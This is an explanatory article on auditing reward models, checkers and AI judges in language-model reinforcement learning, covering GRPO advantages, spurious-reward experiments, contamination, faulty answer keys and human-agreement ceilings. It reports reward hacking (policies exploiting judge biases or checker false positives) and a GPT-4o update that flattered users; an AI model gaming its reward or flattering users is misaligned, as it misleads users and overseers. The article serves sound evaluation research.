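# Auditing reward signals: how to test whether a reward model, checker or AI judge rewards what was intended

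## What a reward signal is, and what it means for one to be faithful

A reward signal is the score that reinforcement learning uses to make some of a model's outputs more likely and others less likely. Large language models first go through a longer phase of training in which they learn to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a scorer scores them, and the training software adjusts the model towards answers with high scores. The designers' intentions affect this phase only through those scores. The scorer may be a second neural network, a short program with an answer key, a suite of software tests, or another language model with grading instructions.

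A reward signal is faithful to the extent that it gives each output the score it would get if someone judged success as the designers intended. An audit tests the scorer, not the model it trains, to find out where and how often its scores depart from that standard.

### One training step

A school mathematics prompt asks for the probability of drawing a red marble at random from a bag of three red and three blue marbles. The answer key is "1/2". The policy (the model being trained) writes four answers, which differ because it samples each word from a probability distribution. Answer A counts three red marbles out of six and ends with "1/2". Answer B makes the same count and ends with "0.5". Answer C argues that there are two colours, so each must have an even chance, and also ends with "1/2". Answer D guesses "1/3". A checker that compares the final characters with the key gives A and C a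 reward of 1, and B and D a reward of 0.

What matters for training is how each answer did against the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. In its usual form it gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

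In the marble group, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and C get an advantage of +1 and B and D get −1. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. GRPO also clips large changes and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, commonly takes its baseline from a separate network that learns to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which avoids the extra computation that network requires.

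Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, a wrong verdict on one answer changes the advantages of all the others. If the checker had accepted "0.5", the rewards would have been 1, 1, 1 and 0, A's advantage would have dropped from +1 to +0.58, and D's would have gone from −1 to −1.73. An accepted answer also gets a larger advantage when fewer others are accepted. In a group of eight with one accepted answer, that answer gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If seven of the eight pass, each of the seven gets only +0.38. So if a bad answer is the only one the checker accepts on a hard prompt, it gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. When all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

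This calculation does not include the intended result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes.

### What the score rests on

The marble checker needs a stored answer and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. In practice, answer checkers extract the final answer from the text, convert it to a standard form and test for equivalence using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. With unit tests, the scorer instead runs the program the policy wrote and checks what it does. Yang and colleagues describe RLEF, a method for competitive programming that runs a program against public tests, returns the results to the policy, and then runs private tests. The reward depends on passing all the tests. Such a score reflects the program's behaviour only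 on the inputs that someone thought to test.

A proof checker requires stronger evidence, namely a complete derivation of a formal statement. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small core program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. The theorem-proving model Kimina Prover was trained with Lean's yes-or-no verdict as the reward. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the problem that a person first posed in words. A check that runs out of time also does not show that the proof is wrong or the statement false.

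Essays and most conversations come with no key and nothing to execute, and for these the score usually rests on human judgement at one remove. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person (or another model) preferred. Skywork Reward, for instance, fits the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ depends on the difference between their scores $s_a$ and $s_b$:

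$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the higher-scoring output is preferred. The model bases its score for a new output on a pattern in past preferences, even though nobody has compared that output with any other.

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, not only its result. It needs labeled steps to train on, and the Math-Shepherd method produces these labels without human annotators. A model writes several continuations from a partial solution, and the latest step's label is the fraction of them that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations from a line of algebra reach that answer, the line gets 0.75. The label measures how often continuations from a step reach the correct answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid.

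An AI judge is a language model that reads an output and grades it, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe one common way to compute the reward. The judge decides whether each criterion holds. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the output earns the weight of each desirable criterion that holds and each undesirable one that does not. The reward is the total earned divided by the sum of all the weights, so it falls between 0 and 1. For example, an invented rubric for a question about chest pain might assign 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to asking about medication, and −2 to naming a diagnosis with certainty. A reply that advises emergency care, ignores medication and names no diagnosis scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. That score depends on both the three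 criteria and the judge's reading of the reply.

Some methods use no outside evidence. Intuitor rewards the policy's confidence, measured by how far its next-word probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. TTRL treats the most common answer in a group as the answer key and rewards every answer that matches it. If three of the four marble answers had been "1/3", TTRL would have rewarded "1/3" whether or not it was correct. These methods assume that confidence, or agreement among samples, correlates with correctness.

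A task's subject matter does not determine what kind of evidence its reward uses. SWE-RL trains a model to repair software but scores each repair by its similarity to a known good one. ReTool lets the policy run Python while it reasons, but rewards it mainly for the final answer. Developers also combine scorers, so an audit may have several to examine. DeepSeek-R1, the model that did most to popularize training on checkable answers, was trained in one stage with only rule-based rewards and in a later stage that added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

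Yang and colleagues treat the resources a reward requires, its independence from the policy and its validity as separate properties. A score that comes from running code is harder for the policy to influence than one that comes from the policy's own confidence, but ranking these scorers by independence doesn't show which are valid. A test suite with gaps can take little compute and be wholly independent of the policy, and still reward the wrong programs.

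### Two ways of dividing the errors

Suppose the designers of the marble exercise wanted the right value reached by sound reasoning, as a teacher would. Answer C fails that standard because its argument would give the same result for a bag with five red marbles and one blue. The table shows the intended reward beside the emitted reward, which is the score that training used.

| Answer | Intended reward | Advantage it would earn | Emitted reward | Advantage it gets |
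|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counts three of six, "1/2" | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B: counts three of six, "0.5" | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: "two colours, so even odds", "1/2" | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| D: guesses "1/3" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both sets of rewards average 0.5, so someone who watched only the average would not notice the error. But the update strengthens the flawed argument in C and weakens B, when it should have done the opposite by the same amount.

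B is a false negative, a good output that the reward signal rejects. C is a false positive, a bad output that it accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that the signal rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Both are one half in this group, and Youden's index, J, combines them into one number. A false positive is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it, which neither rate shows.

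Whether C counts as an error depends on what the designers intended. If they had cared only about the value, the checker would have been right to accept it. Gupta and Joshi note that defining success as a correct final answer, as this kind of training usually does, is a choice, and that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim includes valid reasoning. An auditor therefore needs to know what the score was meant to reward before measuring the scorer's errors.

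B and C also went wrong for different reasons. The criterion "the final answer equals one half" is sound for B, but the checker made a verdict error by misapplying it, since 0.5 equals 1/2. The checker applied the criterion correctly to C, but the criterion leaves out the reasoning, which is a specification error. A checker with better arithmetic would judge B correctly but still accept C. Gupta and Joshi similarly point out that a better AI judge fixes wrong verdicts but not a rubric with the wrong criteria.

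Verdict errors and specification errors can each produce false positives or false negatives. A checker that picked out the first fraction in a text would accept an answer that mentions 1/2 only to dismiss it, which is a verdict error and a false positive. If the criterion demanded a fraction when the designers cared only about the value, rejecting B would be a specification error rather than a verdict error. The output would be the same either way, so one has to know the criterion to tell the two apart, but in a program the criterion and its application are often the same few lines of code.

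The criteria in a rubric are written down, so Mahmoud and colleagues can test separately for wrong verdicts by the judge and for gaps in the rubric. They compare the judge that supplied the training reward with stronger judges on the same prompts, responses and rubrics to find wrong verdicts. They then compare strong judges that follow the rubric with strong judges that grade without one to find what the rubric leaves out.

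### Training scorer, reference and final grader

A training project may need grades for three purposes, and one program or model could in principle supply them all. The training scorer produces the reward signal. The reference provides the verdicts that an audit of that signal treats as correct. The final grader measures the finished model. Mahmoud and colleagues used different graders for these purposes in their medical experiments. A single judge, GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another, scored the policy's answers during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a fixed set of test prompts against the same rubrics and had no influence on training. The policy was then tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark independent of both the judge and the panel.

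Rewarding a model and evaluating it are easy to confuse because the work is so similar. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics both score the quality of generated text, and that researchers have moved scorers from one use to the other. BLEURT, for example, began as an evaluation metric and later served as a reward. He still argues that neither can replace the other, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. For similar reasons, Yang and colleagues call it circular to test a model with a judge from the same family as the one that supplied its training reward.

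A policy trained on the marble checker will learn to write "1/2" instead of "0.5". If the same checker then grades the finished model, it will report an improvement that comes partly from the model no longer writing decimals. A different final grader may hide the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule-based grader for evaluation that takes the answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary and parses expressions with SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Such a grader should accept both forms, so its results would not show that training had penalized decimals. This is one reason Gupta and Joshi want researchers to report the final grader separately from the training scorer. Another is that the same method has scored differently in papers that used different graders.

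### Capability, feedback and tasks

Yang and colleagues also distinguish evaluations by what they examine. Policy capability is whether the model solves held-out problems. Feedback fidelity is whether the reward signal promotes the behaviour its designers intended. Experience quality is whether the training tasks and environments are valid, varied and at a useful level of difficulty. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. A model may improve on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while the tasks it generates for its own training grow steadily less varied, or it may win more head-to-head comparisons by exploiting the judge's biases.

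The separation also helps with diagnosis. If every prompt is so easy that all the answers pass, or so hard that none do, all the advantages are zero and learning stops, however faithful the scorer. The remedy is then better tasks, which evaluators can look for by measuring diversity and how often the current policy solves each task. An audit of the reward takes the tasks as given and examines feedback fidelity. Yang and colleagues think current practice evaluates feedback fidelity much less well than capability. They note that public leaderboards rarely test whether the judge used in training agrees with an independent evaluator.

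## Why the trained model's scores do not show whether its reward was right

A capability score, such as the share of held-out problems that a trained model solves, depends on more than the reward. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) limits which answers training can reinforce. The training problems affect how often those answers earn different rewards, and the optimizer controls how far each update moves the parameters. Different combinations of these factors and the reward can produce the same score, so a high or low score alone does not prove whether the reward was faithful.

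### Four combinations of reward and score

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, produced three of the four possible combinations with one model and one kind of problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on arithmetic expressions that a program had generated at random. Some expressions took five steps to evaluate and others ten, and at each length the model trained on 700 problems and faced 300 others as a test. Many of the answers were long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, so the reward gave partial credit for near misses. For a model's answer $a$ and a correct answer $b$, it was

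$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10 and the model writes 10.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.02 for the relative error, and earns 0.78.

The model improved steadily with this partial-credit reward, so a good reward led to a good score. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, giving the most credit to the worst answers, performance collapsed. In that case a bad reward led to a bad score. They had chosen partial credit because an all-or-nothing check hardly ever rewarded the model, which made training unstable and prone to diverge. That check was a good reward that led to a bad score, since an auditor who compared its verdicts with the correct answers would have found little wrong with it.

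The remaining combination, a bad reward with a good score, is the most troublesome for an auditor, because nobody has a reason to check the reward when the score is good. A bad reward can be harmless. In one experiment, leaky software tests raised the training reward but left held-out accuracy unchanged. But the score can also improve greatly when the reward is bad.

### Gains from random rewards

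In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times on the same mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. They then tested each trained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model had solved 49.4% of them. The table gives the change in score after 300 training steps.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Change on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
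|---|---|---|
| True | it is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the base model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

The random reward carries no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Even if the model was mostly right already, that would not explain the gain, because GRPO penalizes answers that score below their group's average, and most of the penalized answers would have been correct too. Shao and colleagues also set the chance of a reward at 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, and accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. The model stayed the same only when the chance was zero.

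The effect did not carry over to most other models. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models, including versions of Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models still gained from incorrect labels, but Llama and OLMo models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. The effect also did not carry over fully to new problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, true rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and random rewards added 10.2. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than any of the models' training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

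These results also cast doubt on methods that had seemed to work. In the same study, TTRL (the majority-vote method) and a method that trains on a single labeled example both did well on Qwen models but often brought no gain on other model families. A researcher who tested either method only on Qwen could easily have credited the reward with gains that came from the base model.

### Three explanations

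Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. With true rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

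When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But the use of code did not fully explain the gains from training. When they withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the format reward no longer raised accuracy, while the incorrect labels still gave their full gain on MATH-500.

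In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to strengthen a habit to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits large changes. For each token (a word or part of one), GRPO divides the new probability by the old one. Once this ratio leaves a band, often 0.8 to 1.2, clipping cancels any update that would push it further out but allows updates that push it back. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside the band, but outside it only the pushes back towards the band remain.

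Wu and colleagues calculate that a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the top of the band, which is impossible, so it never meets the net downward push. A token with a probability of 0.5 meets resistance at both 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already very likely to write. To test this account, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, and none of those runs showed the same rise in code and accuracy over 650 steps. Further unclipped runs with other random seeds went up or down by chance.

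Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens but think it mostly brings out memorized answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. This is good evidence that its training text included MATH-500 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

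Wu and colleagues used random arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, to test whether memory or mathematical ability explained the gains. On these problems, random rewards and incorrect labels gave at best small, unstable improvements, which faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the original gains was contamination, the presence of test problems in the training text.

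Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards often raised accuracy without clipping and sometimes lowered it with clipping, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues saw. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares the sizes of the two parts and ignores their directions. With random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction, so a much smaller correction that always favours likely tokens could still add up over hundreds of steps.

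Their own explanation is that a model strong enough for its training problems can benefit from random rewards. Take a group of $G$ answers, of which $n_c$ are correct. Chen and colleagues define the damage, $\Delta$, as the reward above the group average that correct answers would have received in total from a true reward but lose under a random one. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

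In a group of 16, this loss, $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, is 4 when eight answers are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. A strong model therefore loses less, and its accuracy should fluctuate less during training, which matches the paper's observations. But the same formula also gives the total advantage that true rewards would have assigned to the correct answers, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why a model improves.

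The experiments are better evidence than the formula that a model's strength affects whether it gains from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When Chen and colleagues trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much improvement, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved steadily early on. They take this as evidence against contamination as the explanation. However, they also report that the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its gain on that benchmark does not rule out memorization.

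Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment does not settle the question either, because Chen and colleagues regard a model's strength as relative to the problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have been weak at ten-step decimal arithmetic. A more decisive test would use problems that are certainly new but that the model can already mostly solve. Newer work has also made the difference between model families look less fixed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although its training prompts contained only random tokens and an instruction to solve the maths problem. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

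Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. All three explanations attribute the gain to something other than the reward, and for an auditor that matters more than which one is right. Habits and memories come from the base model, clipping is part of the optimizer, and strength depends on how the model matches the training problems.

### What an average can hide

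An average score can also hold steady while the model loses abilities. One study that Gupta and Joshi review trained three models with majority-vote rewards. In the pooled results, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, stayed level or rose.

Suppose a model is tested on ten problems. It solves six of them in two attempts out of three, two in one attempt out of four, and the last two never, so its pass@1 is 0.45. A majority vote over its answers is right for the first six problems and wrong for the other four. If training then makes the model give the majority answer every time, its pass@1 rises to 0.60, but it can no longer solve two problems that it sometimes solved before. Only a problem-by-problem comparison, with several attempts at each, would reveal the loss. Gains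 can also be uneven. In an audio study that Gupta and Joshi cite, about two thirds of one improvement came from a single phoneme template.

OpenAI released a model whose reward had a fault that its tests did not measure. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

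Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because both the trial and the new reward depended on what users liked at the time, so flattery could improve the results of both.

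### The test has a scorer too

A model's score on a capability test can also depend on the prompt, how answers are sampled, and which program or model marks them. Gupta and Joshi report that changing how the final answer is extracted can by itself shift results on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 is drawn, by up to 10 points. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt sometimes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training.

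A low starting score makes any later gain look larger. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed wording that surrounds a user's question, substantially lowered the accuracy of the base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent learning was adaptation to that template, which brought the model roughly to the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least outscore the base model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

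### Controls that separate the reward from the rest

The most direct control is to train the same model again, on the same problems and with the same settings, using a reward known not to check whether answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* recommends this as a diagnostic, and Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes both random-reward and format-reward baselines. In the MATH-500 experiment, the true reward raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than the random reward and 15.3 more than the format reward. A 20-point gain from a new reward in that setting would not have been evidence that the reward was right, because training with the random reward produced a larger gain. These differences don't measure exactly what a reward contributes, since true and random rewards may bring out some of the same habits. Results with random rewards also vary considerably between seeds, so one run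 of each is not enough. Chen and colleagues averaged six runs when they compared models.

Training a second model family with the same reward helps researchers avoid mistaking a trait of one family for an effect of the reward. They seldom do this. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. If a reward, whether empty or new, raises scores in one family but not in another, that suggests the gain comes from the base model.

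Tests should be newer than the model, or come from a generator that makes new problems on demand. If only an older benchmark is available, the truncated-problem test gives some idea of how much of it the model has memorized. The final grader should be unrelated to the training judge, and it should score the base model under the prompt and sampling settings that work best for that model.

These controls can show that a reward contributed to a score, but not whether its individual verdicts were right. A reward that beats every baseline may still accept kinds of bad answers that the final test doesn't cover, and training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. To find out which outputs a reward gets wrong, an auditor has to compare its scores with verdicts from another source on the same outputs.

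## Choosing what to compare the reward with

Before choosing a reference, the auditor needs a written definition of success, because competent people working on their own define it differently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote grading criteria for the same exam-style questions. Their lists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two lists for the same question differed by 3.6 on average.

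### Writing down what counts as success

One way to get a definition is to have experts grade real outputs and explain their grades. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at Vanguard, an investment company, for a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites, chosen to vary in whether they changed or copied the original question and whether they found the answer. An expert scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 for whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained the score. The explanations covered four points, which became the rubric: whether the rewrite kept the user's need, kept the important names and numbers, made the query more specific, and was well formed.

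Before training, Bansal and colleagues checked that an AI judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had. They held back the experts' outcome grades for this check but ran it on the same 100 rewrites that the criteria came from. Both the rubric and the check would therefore miss any fault that didn't appear in those rewrites.

The definition should also state how criteria depend on each other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that credit for using evidence should shrink when the facts are wrong, and that a penalty for omitting medical caveats should apply only when a reply gives clinical advice. Without such rules, two graders can agree on every criterion and still give different totals.

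For the marble exercise, a definition might be "the value one half, in any notation, reached by an argument that would also work for a bag with different numbers of marbles." The answer key "1/2" can be used to check the value but not the argument.

### The options

| Reference | Cost | What it covers | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | High for every output | Most tasks in the expert's field | Experts disagree, and labels are few |
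| Crowd preferences | Moderate | Qualities a layperson can see | Raters miss specialist faults |
| Known answers | Very low once a key exists | Questions with a short, definite answer | Keys are wrong or incomplete and ignore reasoning |
| Execution or proof | Low per output, high to set up | Programs and formal mathematics | Tests leave gaps, and formal statements can misstate the problem |
| A stronger AI judge | Low to moderate | Almost any text | The judge may share the reward's biases |
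| A panel of AI judges, by majority | Several times that of one judge | Almost any text | The judges make the same mistakes |

Expert time is the scarcest of these resources. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work in their own field. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so a thousand would take one person about six months of full-time work.

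Crowd raters are cheaper, but their labels are a poor standard for some of the judgements that safety training needs. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 safety-related items with reliable answers. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. Shi and colleagues had selected tasks that were hard for a screening model, so these figures do not apply to crowd work in general.

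Lay raters may also value different things from experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the two groups' ratings of three aspects of emotional support, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing a problem, but agreement between the average lay and expert ratings was only 0.53 and 0.51.

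A stronger AI judge can grade far more outputs than experts can, provided someone has checked it against experts on a sample. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of the three judges on their panel with human graders in medicine and science. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that weights accepted and rejected criteria equally. These scores were within the range of human agreement reported on similar benchmarks, so Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth.

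They also used a different voting rule for each purpose. To choose a training judge, they compared candidates with the panel's majority, which gives a verdict on every criterion. To measure wrongly awarded credit during training, they counted only cases where all three judges rejected the criterion. This leaves out disputed cases, so the count is a lower bound if the judges' unanimous rejections are right.

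### Answer keys can be wrong

Even a reference made of known answers needs its own audit, as an experiment described earlier shows. Shao and colleagues wanted to train a model on labels known to be wrong, so they used answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed to match the key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) read 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct.

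Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find for each problem, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list, and GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the checker had missed. They removed 16.4% of the set because the "wrong" answers were correct. For 9.0% of the set, the answer key had listed only some of the valid answers. The other removed answers matched in meaning but not in form. A model trained on the remaining labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting something in a box, so correct labels probably explain part of the large gain from the "incorrect" reward.

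The 16.4% may overestimate how often the key misjudged an answer, because GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as valid. Zhu and Kang acknowledge this, but it did not matter for their purpose because a mistaken removal only made the dataset smaller. They checked GPT-5's matching of answers by hand on 100 examples and found no errors, which puts the matching error rate below about 3%. This check did not test the lists that GPT-5 Pro wrote.

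The figure is also a share of rejected answers, not of correct ones. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 answers and accepts only correct ones. If it rejects 100 answers and 16 of those are correct, it has rejected 1.7% of the correct answers. If it rejects 800 and 131 of those are correct, it has rejected 40% of them.

Keys for more complicated answers can be much worse. Zhu and Kang checked 600 random examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One author proposed corrections, another verified them, and a third joined when they disagreed. Gupta and Joshi cite other audits that found wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval and errors in about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, a dataset for training process reward models.

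An auditor can find many such errors by sending every case where the reward and the reference disagree to a person who does not know which of them gave which verdict. The same person should also review a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because a reward trained on a faulty key will agree with the key where the key is wrong.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

If people disagree about which outputs are good, no judge can agree with all of them. This limit varies widely between tasks. *MKA* (2026) used rubrics that specify computed values, tolerances and required fields. Pairs of human raters gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, and the automated rater matched a human on 96.2%, so disagreement among humans explains almost none of the automated rater's mismatches.

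In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people worked in pairs, and both partners in each pair labelled the same 30 responses for violations of a behavioural rubric. Partners agreed 88.9% of the time. The AI judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, but with only 90 human comparisons, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. For GDPval, professionals agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with them on 66%.

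The 71% is not itself the highest score that a judge could reach. Suppose each comparison has one right answer out of two, and each expert finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives $a \approx 0.82$. A perfect judge would agree with one expert 82% of the time, and with the majority of three experts about 92% of the time, since

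$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.92$$

Under the same assumptions, the automated grader with 66% agreement would be correct about 75% of the time. A score above the ceiling for the kind of reference used suggests that the judge has learned the raters' shared mistakes, or that it scored high on this sample by chance.

An auditor has to compare like with like, and published comparisons often do not. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, while an AI judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person, because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual variation that makes two people disagree. A fairer test is to leave one person out and check whether that person or the judge agrees more often with the rest. The judge still did well in that test,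 doing at least as well as the person in 84.1% of comparisons. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives the same warning about its own judge, which also agreed with the majority more than people agreed with each other.

The mismatch also affects a judge's agreement when it is expressed as a percentage of the ceiling. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.48 between its judge and the human majority and 0.724 between pairs of experts, and concludes that the judge reaches 67% of human agreement. Using 0.724 as the ceiling instead of 1 accounts for disagreement among experts, but 67% is probably too high because the judge was compared with a majority, which is easier to match than a single expert.

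The choice of reference can change the conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. In one study, the same judge scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

### Reasonable disagreement and rater error

Low agreement can mean that raters were careless or that the question has more than one defensible answer. Adding raters helps with carelessness, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but not when careful people disagree. If 60 of 100 careful raters prefer one reply and 40 prefer the other, recording the majority's choice as correct hides the disagreement, and a reward that gives the other reply a higher score would be counted as wrong.

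Written reasons help to separate the two cases. In the drug-discovery study, the judge and the annotators disagreed about whether seven outputs were complete. In four of these, the judge withheld full marks because a table lacked a column. In two of the four, the annotator had noted the missing column but still chose the label "Complete", a rater error that a second look would correct. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two experts' agreement on whether a reply wrongly endorsed the user's view was only 0.40, far below their agreement on soothing. When trained people apply one construct consistently and another inconsistently, the second construct is a more likely cause than carelessness.

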